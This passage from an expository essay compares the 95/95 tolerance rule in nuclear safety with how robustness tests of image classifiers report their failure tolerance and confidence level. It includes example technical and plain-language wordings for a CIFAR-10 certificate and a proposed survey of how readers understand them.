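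The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a related problem because it uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, while "high confidence" is a judgement about the quality and agreement of the evidence, which is quite different from the confidence level of a statistical test. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers interpreted the likelihood terms as less extreme than the panel intended, and that printing the numerical range next to the term helped. This supports giving numbers in a robustness certificate.

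### The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety

Engineers in other fields have long reported two percentages together. In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many observations one needs to set tolerance limits, which contain at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. His method works for any continuous distribution.

The largest of n random observations can serve as an upper limit for 95% of a population. This limit is too low only if all n observations fall within the lowest 95% of the population. For n = 59, this happens with probability 4.8%, as in the test with 59 copies. The largest of 59 observations is therefore an upper limit for at least 95% of the population, with 95% confidence.

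Nuclear engineers call this combination "95/95". To analyse a reactor accident, they may run a computer simulation 59 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, such as material properties. If the fuel temperature stays below the legal limit in all 59 runs, they can claim with 95% confidence that it would do so in at least 95% of possible runs. In its review guidance for fuel cooling, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission also asks for a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod will not lose effective heat transfer to the water.

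With the two values fixed in advance, an applicant can't improve a result by choosing a more lenient tolerance or significance level. Reviewers also know which percentage is which without working it out from a formula.

The largest of 59 values varies a lot from one analysis to the next. In nine out of ten analyses, between 0.09% and 5% of all possible runs lie above it. Engineers can instead use the third-largest of 124 values, which narrows the range to about 0.7% to 5% and makes it easier for a good design to pass. If 2% of all possible runs exceed the legal limit, the design passes about 30% of the time with 59 runs and 55% of the time with 124. The number of runs has to be fixed, because an engineer who could repeat a failed analysis with fresh runs until one passed would defeat the purpose of the rule. All these figures assume that the distributions of the uncertain inputs are realistic.

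Papers on robustness have no such convention. Zhang and colleagues chose κ = 5% because they consider it widely accepted in practice, but combined it with values of α from 10% to 10⁻³⁰. Mu and Lim's default is 10% for both. Zhang and colleagues also cite ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guideline on safety standards, for the principle that some risk always remains. This is a reason to allow a tolerance above zero, but it does not determine how large the tolerance should be.

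A common α would be useful for most comparisons, because α concerns the reliability of the test and not the use of the classifier. Standardising κ is harder, because a 5% failure rate might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for steering a car.

A rule for classifiers would also need more than two numbers. The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety applies to one reactor design, whereas a robustness score covers many images. The score depends on the number of copies of each image even when κ and α are fixed, and a claim about the population needs its own confidence level.

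### Reporting a test on 1,000 photographs

Suppose the earlier test, in which 700 of 1,000 images passed, used CIFAR-10 photographs and random changes of up to 8/255. A technical report could state the result as follows:

> The testers drew 1,000 images at random from the population that CIFAR-10 represents. For each image, they drew 59 independent perturbations, uniformly from all changes within 8/255 in the maximum norm. An image passed if the classifier labelled the original and all 59 perturbed copies correctly. An image with a failure rate above κ = 5% passes with probability at most α = 5%. In the test, 700 images passed. At 95% confidence over repeated draws of images and perturbations, at least 65.8% of images in the population are correctly classified and have a failure rate of at most 5%. At the same confidence, at most 2.5% of passes in the long run go to images that do not meet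 this standard. The result does not cover adversarial attacks, other kinds of perturbation or images from other populations, and it does not identify which of the 700 passes are false.

The 65.8% and 2.5% figures both follow from the lower limit of 67.5% on the share of images that pass. The 2.5% is included because readers are likely to look for the share of false certificates, and may use α instead if that share isn't given.

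The surveys suggest that many readers will still misread "at 95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the population share is at least 65.8%. This error does little harm with 1,000 images, because a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior on the share of images that pass gives almost the same limit. Misreading α for the individual images is much more harmful, because in a bad population every certificate could be false.

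For a general reader, the same result could be put like this:

> Testers made 59 copies of each of 1,000 photographs, changing the colours slightly at random in each copy. A computer program recognised the original and every copy correctly for 700 of the photographs, though some may have passed by luck. The testers conclude that, for at least 65 out of every 100 photographs of this kind, the program recognises the original and makes a mistake on no more than 1 in 20 random colour changes. If they repeated the test many times with new photographs, they would set the figure of 65 too high in at most 1 test in 20. The test does not show how well the program handles blurred pictures, other kinds of photograph, or changes that someone has chosen on purpose to fool it.

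This version replaces most percentages with counts. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solve screening-test problems more often when given counts of cases instead of probabilities. Those problems require working out how many positive results are false, which readers also get wrong with α. However, the participants did not have to distinguish two levels of probability, so the finding only suggests that counts would help here.

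The plain version uses "1 in 20" twice, once for mistakes on altered copies and once for tests that give too high a figure. Each has its own sentence, but some readers may still mix them up. Using 1% for one of them would make them easier to tell apart, although testers should choose κ to suit the application, not the wording.

A survey could show whether readers understand either version. It should mix true and false statements and allow "I don't know", following García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's criticism. For example, it might include the true statement that a photograph could pass one test and fail the next, and the false statement that each of the 700 photographs has a 5% chance of having passed by luck. Respondents who accept both at the same rate are probably guessing, while those who accept only the false one have misunderstood the certificate.
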